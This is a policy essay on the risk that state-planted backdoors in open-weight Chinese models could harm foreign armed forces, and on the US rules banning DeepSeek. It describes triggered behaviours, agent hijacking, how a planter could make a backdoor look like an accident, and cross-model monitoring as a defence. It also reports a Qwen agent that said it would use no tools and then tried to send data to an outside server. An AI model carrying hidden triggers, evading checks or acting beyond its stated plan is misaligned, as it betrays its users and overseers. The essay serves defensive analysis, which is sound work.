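A model that reviews code could do harm less noticeably by failing to report an existing flaw. In the same test, MiniMax M2.5 repeatedly refused to check the code of an American weapons system for security problems. The user can see a refusal and give the job to someone else, but a model with a planted behaviour could accept the job and report that the code was fine.

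The rival still has to find out which programs contain the flaw and then reach them. A flaw in a ship's software may be useless to an attacker if the ship is cut off from outside networks and the attacker has no other way to access the software.

### Advising planners

Planners can use a model to compare options, estimate losses or play the enemy in a war game. American work on AI for military decisions tends to focus on planning and managing forces, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The article's examples are Palantir's Maven Smart System and the Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network, neither of which is known to contain a Chinese model.

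A trigger here could be the name of an ally or an island. The model might then slightly overstate the risks of acting quickly, so that a commander chooses to wait. This is the hardest of the four uses to check, because nobody knows the right answer at the time, and often not afterwards.

Suppose a model recommends waiting in 60 per cent of cases that mention a particular island and in 50 per cent of similar cases that don't. The staff would need nearly 400 cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. They won't face that many real crises, but they could run simulated ones if they already suspected that the island's name was a trigger.

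The harm to planning is limited because many people see a plan, and experienced officers will challenge a recommendation that looks wrong. War games may be more vulnerable. If a model makes the same strategy look bad in game after game, it could influence what a force buys and practises for years. Ordinary political bias in the model could have the same effect.

### Acting with tools

An agent can do harm before anyone reads its output. In one example for EdgeRunner's Command-Nested, the model responds to a single request by looking up a person's address, finding a file and emailing it. An agent with similar access in a headquarters could also delete records, change who may read them or order the wrong spare parts. The trigger could be in any message, document or folder name the agent reads.

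A closed network would stop the email from leaving the country, but the agent could still delete the records. People are also most likely to notice the harm in this use, because files go missing and a well-designed system logs every step. But an administrator who reads the log an hour later can only repair the damage. A planted behaviour in an agent therefore suits a rival that wants a single disruptive failure better than a rival that wants to stay hidden for years.

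### What the planter can't control

The developer of an open-weight model releases the same weights to everyone and can't know what a foreign army will do with them. The fuel example works only if the army chooses this model, uses it for fuel reports and supplies that particular port. A broader behaviour, like the one Hu and colleagues chose, depends less on luck, but it will also appear in more places outside the army, where someone may discover it.

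The planter also can't test the behaviour in the version of the model that the force has fine-tuned, compressed and connected to other systems, only in its own copy. In Zhan and colleagues' largest model, even a behaviour designed to survive retraining worked only 36 per cent of the time afterwards. A commander who had to time an attack wouldn't want to depend on that, but might still welcome it as an extra advantage.

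A rival may also be able to get the same result more easily by hacking. In August 2026, the FBI, NSA and CNMF warned in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) of hackers who had developed their own platforms for breaking into American and foreign networks. The group dates from 2018, according to NSA (2026). In 2025, CISA and its partners described a sustained campaign by Chinese state hackers to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure around the world. A hacker inside a network can look around, pick a target and try again after a failure.

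Chinese models can help with hacking even without a planted behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that hackers used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October.

Agent hijacking is easier still, because the attacker needs no access to the model's training, and in tests it has worked against both Chinese and American models. False documents can mislead a human analyst or a summarising model from any developer. According to Haver, the PLA probably fears that foreign counterintelligence services will use AI to produce such documents.

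| Method | What the attacker needs | Can the attacker adjust it later? | Does it work on a closed network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Access to the model's training, and a force that adopts the model | No | Yes, if the trigger appears there |
| Ordinary hacking | A way into the network | Yes, while access lasts | Only with an insider or an infected device |
| Agent hijacking | A way to get text to the agent | Yes, by sending new text | Yes, if staff import the text, but it can't send data out |
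| False documents | A source that the force reads | Yes | Yes, if staff import them |

Planting a behaviour has its clearest advantage over other attacks when the target is a closed network, which is hard to hack into. The military installs the model, so there is no break-in to detect, and the trigger can be an ordinary word that no filter would remove. Instructions written to hijack a model can also enter a closed network, but they have to be in the text the model reads, where a filter or a person might spot them.

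The third premise is therefore plausible for harm that doesn't depend on timing, such as flaws in software or bias in war games, and for agents with broad permissions. It is much less plausible for an effect that has to happen on a particular day. A planted behaviour could still do serious damage by luck in a crisis, but the rival couldn't count on it.

### Limiting the damage

Uren points out that any AI system may have security risks that are hard to detect, and that organisations should allow for this wherever the system was made. Most available protections work against planted behaviours, agent hijacking and ordinary mistakes alike.

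The easiest safeguard is to give the model narrow permissions. A summariser doesn't need to delete files, and an agent that orders spare parts doesn't need email. Defense One (2026) describes a military AI supplier that is working with the US Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. Its models can't choose their own way of doing a task without the operator's permission, and its processes are designed so that people can audit them. Asking for permission slows the work, and an operator who has to approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

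Reviewing code uses up some of the time that a coding model saves. The models in Booz Allen's test wrote about 460,000 lines, which would take a person about 1,500 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. Scanners are much faster but mainly find known types of flaw, so a force might reserve human review for code that handles passwords, communications or weapons.

Independent sources protect against a summariser that leaves things out. Some analysts can keep reading the original reports, and a commander can ask units directly. This takes up the time of people the model was supposed to free for other work.

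A force can also have a second model check the first. Ask Sage has models from several companies check each other's answers, with further checks by conventional software, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Suppose a second model reads the same 5,000 reports, flags nine of the ten that the first wrongly dropped, and disagrees with it on 5 per cent of the rest for innocent reasons. Staff would have about 260 disagreements to settle each day. Three people could do that at five minutes per disagreement, and they would probably notice the problem on the first day. With random checks, the force would need about 14 people to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one wrongly dropped report on the first day. The force would have to pay for the extra computing, and real models might disagree far more often.

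The second model should have a different ancestry, because two derivatives of Qwen could share the same planted behaviour. Two models from different Chinese companies are a safer combination, but the same state could have put pressure on both. An American model is a better check on a Chinese model, though it may not be fully independent. If Chinese companies distilled American models by training on their output, as the NSA, CISA and FBI say, the Chinese and American models may make some of the same ordinary mistakes. But that output went from the American model to the Chinese one, so it could not have given the American model a behaviour that the Chinese developer planted.

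A force also needs a replacement ready in case it finds a planted behaviour in its model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that replacing models derived from Chinese ones can take months. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models, it allowed six months to remove Claude from its classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The article expected retraining staff to take much longer. Keeping a second model ready means fine-tuning and testing both models and training people to use them. Without a second model, a force that discovered a planted behaviour during a crisis would have to keep using the compromised one or do the work by hand.

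## Whether a rival state would plant behaviours in its firms' models

A rival state would still have to decide that planting a behaviour was worth the trouble. Officials who argue that China would do it usually cite Chinese law and the military customers of Chinese AI companies. Those facts are relevant to whether Beijing could get a company's help, but they don't show that it wants to plant anything. The argument is mostly about legal power and intent, because China almost certainly has the technical ability. Academic teams have planted lasting behaviours in open models on modest budgets.

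### The duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help, and anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge.

Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that earlier laws had mainly obliged people to help catch spies, while China's new National Intelligence Law also obliged them to help with China's own spying. On that reading, an agency could ask Alibaba to secretly add examples to a model's training data, and Alibaba would have to comply and keep the request secret.

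Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreign critics make too much of Article 7, which he reads as a general statement of duty, limited on paper by other articles. But he notes that the authorities have many other ways to put pressure on companies. Donald Clarke of George Washington University made a related point about Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, after a Chinese law firm told American regulators that no Chinese law lets the government order manufacturers to install backdoors. Clarke replied that the wording of the statutes matters less than whether a company could refuse such an order, and that no independent court would protect a company that did.

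So the scholars disagree more about the text than about the practice. The government has already punished Alibaba for displeasing it. In November 2021 one of the company's engineers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

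American statements about Chinese law mostly concern data. In a press release carried in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, said that Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collect from American firms if Beijing asked. He also said their models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but the legal argument doesn't support this. A company can hand over a log in an afternoon, whereas planting a behaviour means altering a product, checking that the alteration works and hiding it for years from colleagues and customers. Article 7 might be read broadly enough to cover both, but a state that routinely obtains data from its companies may never have tried to get them to plant a behaviour.

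### Companies with military ties

The House committees write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses. One annex to the committees' report is classified. Another concerns Zhipu (Z.ai) and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for military network operations. The US Commerce Department had already restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025 by adding it to the Entity List, saying that the company helped to modernise the PLA.

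The House Select Committee found in 2025 that DeepSeek sends Americans' data through infrastructure connected to a "Chinese military company", according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. That phrase comes from a Pentagon list that includes China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, so it can make the connection sound more military than it is. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but published no evidence.

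These ties make a secret request easier. An intelligence officer would already know whom to call at a company with military contracts, and some of its staff would be used to keeping secrets. But the ties also give the state a reason to keep the models sound, since its own forces use them. Selling to an army is also ordinary business for an AI company, as Meta's offer of Llama to American defence contractors showed. No public evidence shows a Chinese official asking a company to alter a model for foreign users.

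### What other states have done with trusted suppliers

States have corrupted trusted products before. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history. Friendly governments could buy secure machines, while others got machines whose output looked random but had weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read the messages.

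Most of Crypto AG's employees never knew that the CIA and the BND owned the company. It dismissed one engineer in 1977 after he fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing of the operation. He later voiced his suspicions in public, and several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran kept buying. The BND decided that the risk of exposure had become too great and sold its share in 1993, while the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

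This is strong evidence that a state will run such an operation for decades if the rewards are large enough. It has three weaknesses as a guide to AI models. The spies owned the company, so they didn't have to force anyone to cooperate. They could sell a different machine to each customer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model publishes one file for everyone. They also benefited by intercepting radio traffic, whereas a false fuel summary on a closed network sends nothing back to whoever planted the behaviour.

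A closer precedent is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the American standards agency NIST published in 2006 and the NSA had promoted. Anyone could read the whole design. It uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on a mathematical curve. At each step a secret number $s$ produces an output from $sQ$ and the next secret number from $sP$. Someone who knows a number $e$ for which $P = eQ$ can recover $sQ$ from the output and calculate

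$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,$$

which gives away every number that follows. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, but they couldn't show that anybody actually knew $e$. The strongest evidence that the NSA had meant to weaken the standard came in 2013, in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Two years later Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's $Q$ with a different one, and so could take over the weakness for their own use.

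Dual EC resembles an open-weight model in that anyone could examine the published product while its secret stayed hidden. Experts suspected a backdoor within about a year, but good evidence of intent came only from a leak. Researchers might likewise find something odd in a model and then argue for years about whether it was deliberate.

| Case | The state's hold on the supplier | Who received the altered product | Main difference from an open-weight model |
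|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | Secret ownership | Selected governments | Different customers got different machines |
| Dual EC, from 2006 | Influence over a public standard | Everyone who adopted it | The weakness could be written down as an equation |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | None, since Russian intelligence broke in | About 18,000 customers | The intruders could send commands afterwards |
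| Hezbollah's pagers, 2024 | Israeli front companies | One organisation | Israel chose the moment to set them off |

A state can tamper with a company's product without its management knowing. Russian hackers did this to the American firm SolarWinds by altering an update to its network software, and a Chinese agency could do the same by recruiting one engineer at an AI lab. Israel's exploding pagers are the best precedent for a dormant behaviour with a military effect, but Israel tailored them to one buyer, Hezbollah, and triggered them by radio. It would be much harder to hit one army at a chosen time through a file that anyone can download.

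All the states in the table except Russia are Western or Western allies. The best-known allegation against China is a 2018 report in *Le Monde* that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it, and even if true, it would be a case of leakage.

Britain's inspection of Huawei provides some evidence against Chinese state tampering with firms' products. British specialists spent years examining the company's source code at a dedicated centre, probably the closest inspection any Chinese technology supplier had received from a foreign government. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects, which reflected careless engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe they were the result of Chinese state interference.

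### What Beijing would put at risk

China's leaders want other countries to use Chinese models. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation, which Homeland Security News Wire sees as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad. If a planted behaviour were proven in Qwen or DeepSeek, those governments would have a reason to distrust all Chinese models.

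Crypto AG could replace a suspicious machine, but released weights would remain as evidence. Armies also change models, and a planter who doesn't know when a war will come would have to plant the behaviour again in each new version. If each release carried a 5 per cent risk of discovery, ten releases would carry a risk of

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Chinese labs bring out capable models every few months, so they could reach ten releases within a few years.

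The PLA would be running the same weights, so a planted behaviour could be used against it too. A trigger taken from American paperwork would rarely appear in Chinese documents, but an American agency that found the trigger could slip it into material that PLA units read, much as an outsider took over the weakness in Juniper's firewalls. The state could give its own forces a clean copy, but more people would then have to know why the forces needed one. Engineers who know such a secret can also change jobs or move abroad, and some have worked for firms in both countries, such as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work for OpenAI.

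These costs would deter a government concerned mainly with trade, but they would matter less to one preparing for war over Taiwan. China would probably lose most of its Western customers once fighting began, so only discovery before the war would lose it much additional business. An intelligence service may also underrate costs that fall on other ministries. The CIA and the BND faced the same risk of exposure at Crypto AG and reached opposite conclusions about it.

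Chinese companies have lost business on suspicion alone. American carriers had to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment under a $5 billion programme, although no one had published proof of a planted backdoor in it. Such treatment may weaken the incentive to behave well, but Chinese AI companies still have one, because most bans on their models cover governments and leave a large commercial market, at home and in third countries, which the companies work hard to keep. When users found that Zhipu's ZCode programming tool might upload their project data, the company overhauled its security and removed the upload paths, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026).

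China also benefits from the spread of its models without planting anything. CNAS (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that widespread adoption gives Chinese intelligence more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. An intelligence service that gets access to those reports can exploit accidental flaws, which are much easier to deny than planted behaviours.

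### The Qwen upload attempts

The closest anyone has come to discovering a planted behaviour was in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran a routine cyber security test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model made by its competitor Alibaba. The testers asked the model for a rule that would detect malicious downloads. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The test system had no internet connection, so the attempt failed.

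Model weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but an agent can, because the software around the model carries out the commands the model writes. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which at ten million actions a week could still mean up to 100 attempts a week. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the attempts.

Other researchers suggested that the behaviour was accidental. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains that Alibaba may have trained the model in thousands of practice environments that stored files on Alibaba's cloud, which would have taught the model to save files there. Critics also objected that Cohere had investigated the behaviour by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without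 such help, and published its records.

*Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, summarises the follow-up tests. Several security companies reproduced the behaviour. Zenity Labs found that requests sent to a second Alibaba server, in Singapore, came from the Qwen3.8 family, but it found no clear trigger for them. Vals AI, which evaluates models, noted that many of the Singapore requests contained invented details. None of the companies ruled out a backdoor, but each thought an accident more likely.

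They were probably right. A spy would be unlikely to choose an address belonging to the model's own developer, or to upload placeholder text at random moments. Outsiders caught behaviour that occurred less than once in 100,000 actions, and others confirmed it within days, so a planter can't count on rarity alone to hide conspicuous behaviour. But the experts still couldn't establish intent, even with access to the weights. If Alibaba had planted a behaviour that looked just as accidental, it could have given the same innocent explanation, and the scandal might have been small. Fear of discovery should therefore deter crude planting more than planting that looks like a bug.

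No case of planting has been publicly confirmed, which is some evidence that it isn't common. This is weaker evidence against rare, careful operations, because they could stay hidden for much longer than these models have existed. DeepSeek's best-known models are only about two years old, while Crypto AG kept its owners secret for half a century.

### Openly weakened models and export controls

State influence over released models was easiest to see in the autumn of 2026, and it was mostly public. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft as requiring a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that passes one of three thresholds:

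- at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training, about five times what the largest Chinese models are thought to have used
- at least two trillion weights, which only four Chinese models had at the time
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

China's draft list of export controls would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and of agents designed for national defence, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the list took effect. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights.

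China's commerce ministry said it wanted its planned AI export curbs to stop non-state actors and other malicious users from attacking infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The curbs would exempt technology already in the public domain, and open-source exports could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

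Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported in November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker skills in cyber attack and better ones in defence. Tencent cut back the attack functions in its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship Qwen. It isn't clear how much of this was obedience, because American companies were also restricting their best hacking models and a closed Qwen is easier to charge for. Z.ai had carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

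Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and said this lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's own cyber test, up from 33 for its predecessor, because better general programming skills also made it better at hacking. Colville concludes that filtering slows such gains but does not stop them. We can infer little about planted behaviours from this result, because a narrow response to a chosen trigger needs only a modest number of examples, while a broad skill is hard to keep out of a model that is good at related work.

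Moonshot announced the reduction, so it was not a planted behaviour. But it shows that a developer can adjust a model's military usefulness before release, and the draft shows that Beijing wants a say in what leaves the country. Beijing can also enforce its decisions. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, but a Chinese security review forced the deal to be reversed.

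The controls fit badly with a plan to spread compromised models. A state that had planted behaviours in its best models would want foreign armies and contractors to download them freely, but Beijing treats strong weights as valuable assets that it may be sharing too readily. A licensing system could still make planting easier later. If companies start to prepare one version for export and keep another at home, the PLA will no longer run the same weights as everyone else, and the state could alter only the export version, as the CIA did with Crypto AG's machines. Officials would also have a routine reason to examine models before release. There is no sign that the drafters intended to make planting easier.

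### China's suspicions of American products

China applies much the same reasoning to American technology. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts had described tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

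The regulator's case rested on technical capability and a possible legal power. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would have required exported chips to verify their location, but it was not law. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since Washington had just allowed H20 sales to resume and Chinese chipmakers wanted those customers. Still, the suspicion had some basis. Two weeks later Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling to China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, but were not part of the design of Nvidia's chips.

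When several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would "never ask any company or individual to collect or store data against laws". The Telegraph India's *Actions amounted to politicisation of trade* connects his remark with the National Intelligence Law. The denial covers only illegal requests, so it does not rule out requests allowed under that law. It also concerns only data, because the reporter had asked about data leaks.

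In October 2026, after the American order against DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry complained that Washington was "overstretching" national security, according to CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and threatened countermeasures. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, said the order would raise costs for American agencies. None of them discussed planted behaviours, but the American notice gave them little to answer on that subject. It relied mainly on the risk that data would reach servers in China, according to The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*.

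American official intentions on covert tampering are better documented than Chinese ones. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advised secretly spoiling the answers that Chinese companies use for distillation, and no comparable Chinese advice is public. The American advice did not extend to planting dormant behaviours.

### How likely the decision is

The fourth premise is most plausible when a state expects a war, can get a few people at a company to help, and has a behaviour that would pass for an accident. It is least plausible for a crude behaviour in a flagship model in peacetime, because the state would be risking an industry it has spent years promoting for an effect that depends on how a foreign army uses the model. A reasonable guess is that there is a few per cent chance that the state has planted something with military use in any one flagship release. Public evidence doesn't allow a precise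 figure, and the guess should rise if relations between China and the United States get much worse.

A specialised derivative made for a single contractor or ministry would be a better place to plant a behaviour than a famous model. Few people outside the customer would test it, the PLA wouldn't run it, and whoever planted the behaviour could choose a trigger to suit the customer's work. A supplier could plant one in a model built on American weights as easily as in one built on Chinese weights. An army that worries only about famous Chinese models might overlook the products that a careful intelligence service would prefer.

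## Government bans on DeepSeek and other foreign models

Governments that restrict Chinese AI have mostly started with DeepSeek, its best-known developer. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within four days the US Navy told its members not to use it for work or personally, citing security and ethical concerns about its origin. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking the chatbot the following week. On 28 January the White House confirmed that the National Security Council was reviewing the model, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

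American partners acted just as quickly. On 31 January, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek. Australia banned it from government systems and devices on 4 February, and South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked it on their computers the same week.

These governments were mostly worried about data. At a House hearing that April, the subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, said that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party "a backdoor to this sensitive information", according to the transcript by Hendrix and Lennett (2025). He meant what people type into the service, not a behaviour hidden in the weights. American rules have since extended from the app to the weights, but to varying degrees.

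### What section 1532 requires

The main rule for the American armed forces is section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The section gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The term means any AI developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, or by a company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. A company is also covered if High Flyer holds at least a 20 per cent stake in it, directly or indirectly. The ban extends to "successor" AI, but Congress didn't define what makes one model the successor of another.

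The ban on using covered AI also applies to contractors, but only when they are performing a Pentagon contract. An engineering company could use DeepSeek to write brochures for its civilian products, but it would break the law if a programmer used it on a Pentagon radar contract.

For other Chinese developers the section demands much less. Within the same 30 days, the Secretary had to "consider issuing" guidance to remove AI made by a "covered artificial intelligence company" if he determined that the AI posed a risk to national security. A company is covered if it makes or provides AI and meets any one of four tests:

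- It is on the Consolidated Screening List, the Commerce Department's combined list of companies under export restrictions and sanctions.
- It is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list.
- It is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries owns, controls or influences it, without safeguards that satisfy the Secretary.

Most large Chinese labs would meet at least one test. Z.ai meets the first because Commerce put it on the Entity List, which is part of the screening list. The ban on contractors extends to such a company's AI only after the Secretary also decides that the AI is a risk and issues the guidance.

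Many summaries leave out that step. The law firm WilmerHale says in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) that the section stops the Pentagon from using AI domiciled in the listed countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it in much the same way, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) treats the four tests as part of the definition of covered AI. Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) describes the section correctly. A contractor who relied on one of the other summaries would conclude that using Qwen on a Pentagon contract was already illegal.

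There is no public sign that the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ever issued the guidance. The section doesn't require him to publish his decision or tell Congress, so he may have decided against guidance or issued it privately. In November 2026 the House committees were still asking for federal restrictions to go beyond DeepSeek, which suggests that no general ban existed. The Pentagon's ban is therefore certain only for models from DeepSeek and High Flyer, although it is commonly described as a ban on Chinese models.

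A Pentagon office that wants to keep Qwen out can also cite a July 2025 memo from Hegseth. He wrote that the department would not buy hardware or software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" that endangered its missions, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Directs DoD CIO to Ensure IT Capabilities Are Protected From Adversaries*. The memo followed reports that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems. Its wording could cover almost any Chinese model but names none, so two offices could reach opposite decisions about the same product.

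### Waivers

The Secretary can waive section 1532 case by case for scientifically valid research; for evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security; for counterterrorism, counterintelligence "or other operational military activities supporting national security"; and for mission-critical functions.

The Pentagon needs the exception for testing, because its specialists can't search DeepSeek's models for planted behaviours without running them. The exceptions for military operations and mission-critical functions are harder to defend, because they cover much of what an armed force does and would allow a DeepSeek model into the systems where a planted behaviour could do the most harm. The Secretary must take the steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk, but Congress set no minimum standard and didn't ask for a report on waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether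 he has granted any.

### The rule for intelligence agencies

Section 6604 of the same act is narrower. It gave the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) 60 days to write standards requiring intelligence agencies and their contractors to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. These systems handle classified information or serve intelligence and military missions, and do not include ordinary payroll or personnel software. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* has the full text.

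An application or service is something that DeepSeek offers to users, so weights that an analyst downloaded and installed on an isolated server are neither in the usual sense of the words. Section 1532 is much broader and covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. Congress probably intended the difference, though two committees may have drafted the sections separately.

For models on closed networks, Congress relied on testing instead. Section 6603 requires testing standards and benchmarks for publicly available models in classified intelligence systems, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. But a model could pass these tests and still have a planted behaviour that only a narrow trigger activates. GovWin also lists section 6703, which restricts intelligence agencies' contracts with Chinese military companies. This restriction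 wouldn't affect an agency that downloaded a free model without contracting with its developer.

### The three orders of 2026

The broadest restrictions come from exclusion and removal orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act created an interagency council that studies risky suppliers and recommends action. The secretaries of defence and homeland security and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) can then each order a product removed or excluded from the systems they oversee, as Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains. The first order came in September 2025, when the DNI's office excluded Acronis, a Swiss software company, from certain intelligence contracts and systems.

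Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026. It took effect immediately for civilian agencies, but the department did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from 24 July to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. The agencies had received instructions in July, but many contractors probably first learned of the order in October.

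Contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them on a contract. They must report anything they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

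That last phrase appears in the part of the order about removing products from agency systems. The part about purchasing, as Legal 500 quotes it, names only the products of DeepSeek and its affiliates. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy another company's DeepSeek-based tool and then have to remove it. The department is very unlikely to have meant this, and Reuters reported in *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, published by The Straits Times, that the purchasing ban also covers such tools.

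The civilian order exempts the Defense Department (which the Trump administration now also calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and all national security systems. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders. Both appear only in a spreadsheet on the government's contracting website, without reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The law firm says the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed with DeepSeek implementations, some of which the Defense Department's order doesn't cover.

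### Four cases

The rules differ most in how they treat models that several companies have worked on.

| Rule | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server | A version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | An American product built on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (Pentagon and its contractors) | Banned | Banned | Almost certainly banned | Allowed unless the Secretary issues guidance |
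| Section 6604 (national security systems of intelligence agencies) | Banned | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Homeland Security order (civilian agencies) | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| War Department and DNI orders | Banned | Very probably banned | Very probably banned | Allowed |

Every rule covers the DeepSeek app, and a ban does the most good there because it stops government staff from sending their prompts to servers in China.

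Section 1532 requires the removal of DeepSeek's weights even from isolated servers, where the model cannot send data to its developer. This requirement makes sense if Congress feared a planted behaviour, thought the model too easy to hijack, or wanted a simple rule that avoided inspecting each installation.

DeepSeek did the final training on the distilled Llama and released it, so "developed by DeepSeek" fits. That description would fit less well if an American contractor collected R1's answers and trained Llama on them itself, and section 1532 probably wouldn't cover the resulting model. The contractor could still break the law by running R1 under a Pentagon contract to get the answers. Under the Homeland Security order, the result depends on whether training on DeepSeek's answers counts as using a "DeepSeek implementation", and lawyers could argue either way.

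The same gap applies to Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model that very probably started from DeepSeek V3. A civilian agency that had installed it would almost certainly have to remove it. The Pentagon would have to decide whether Rakuten's fine-tuned version was still AI "developed by" DeepSeek, or perhaps a "successor".

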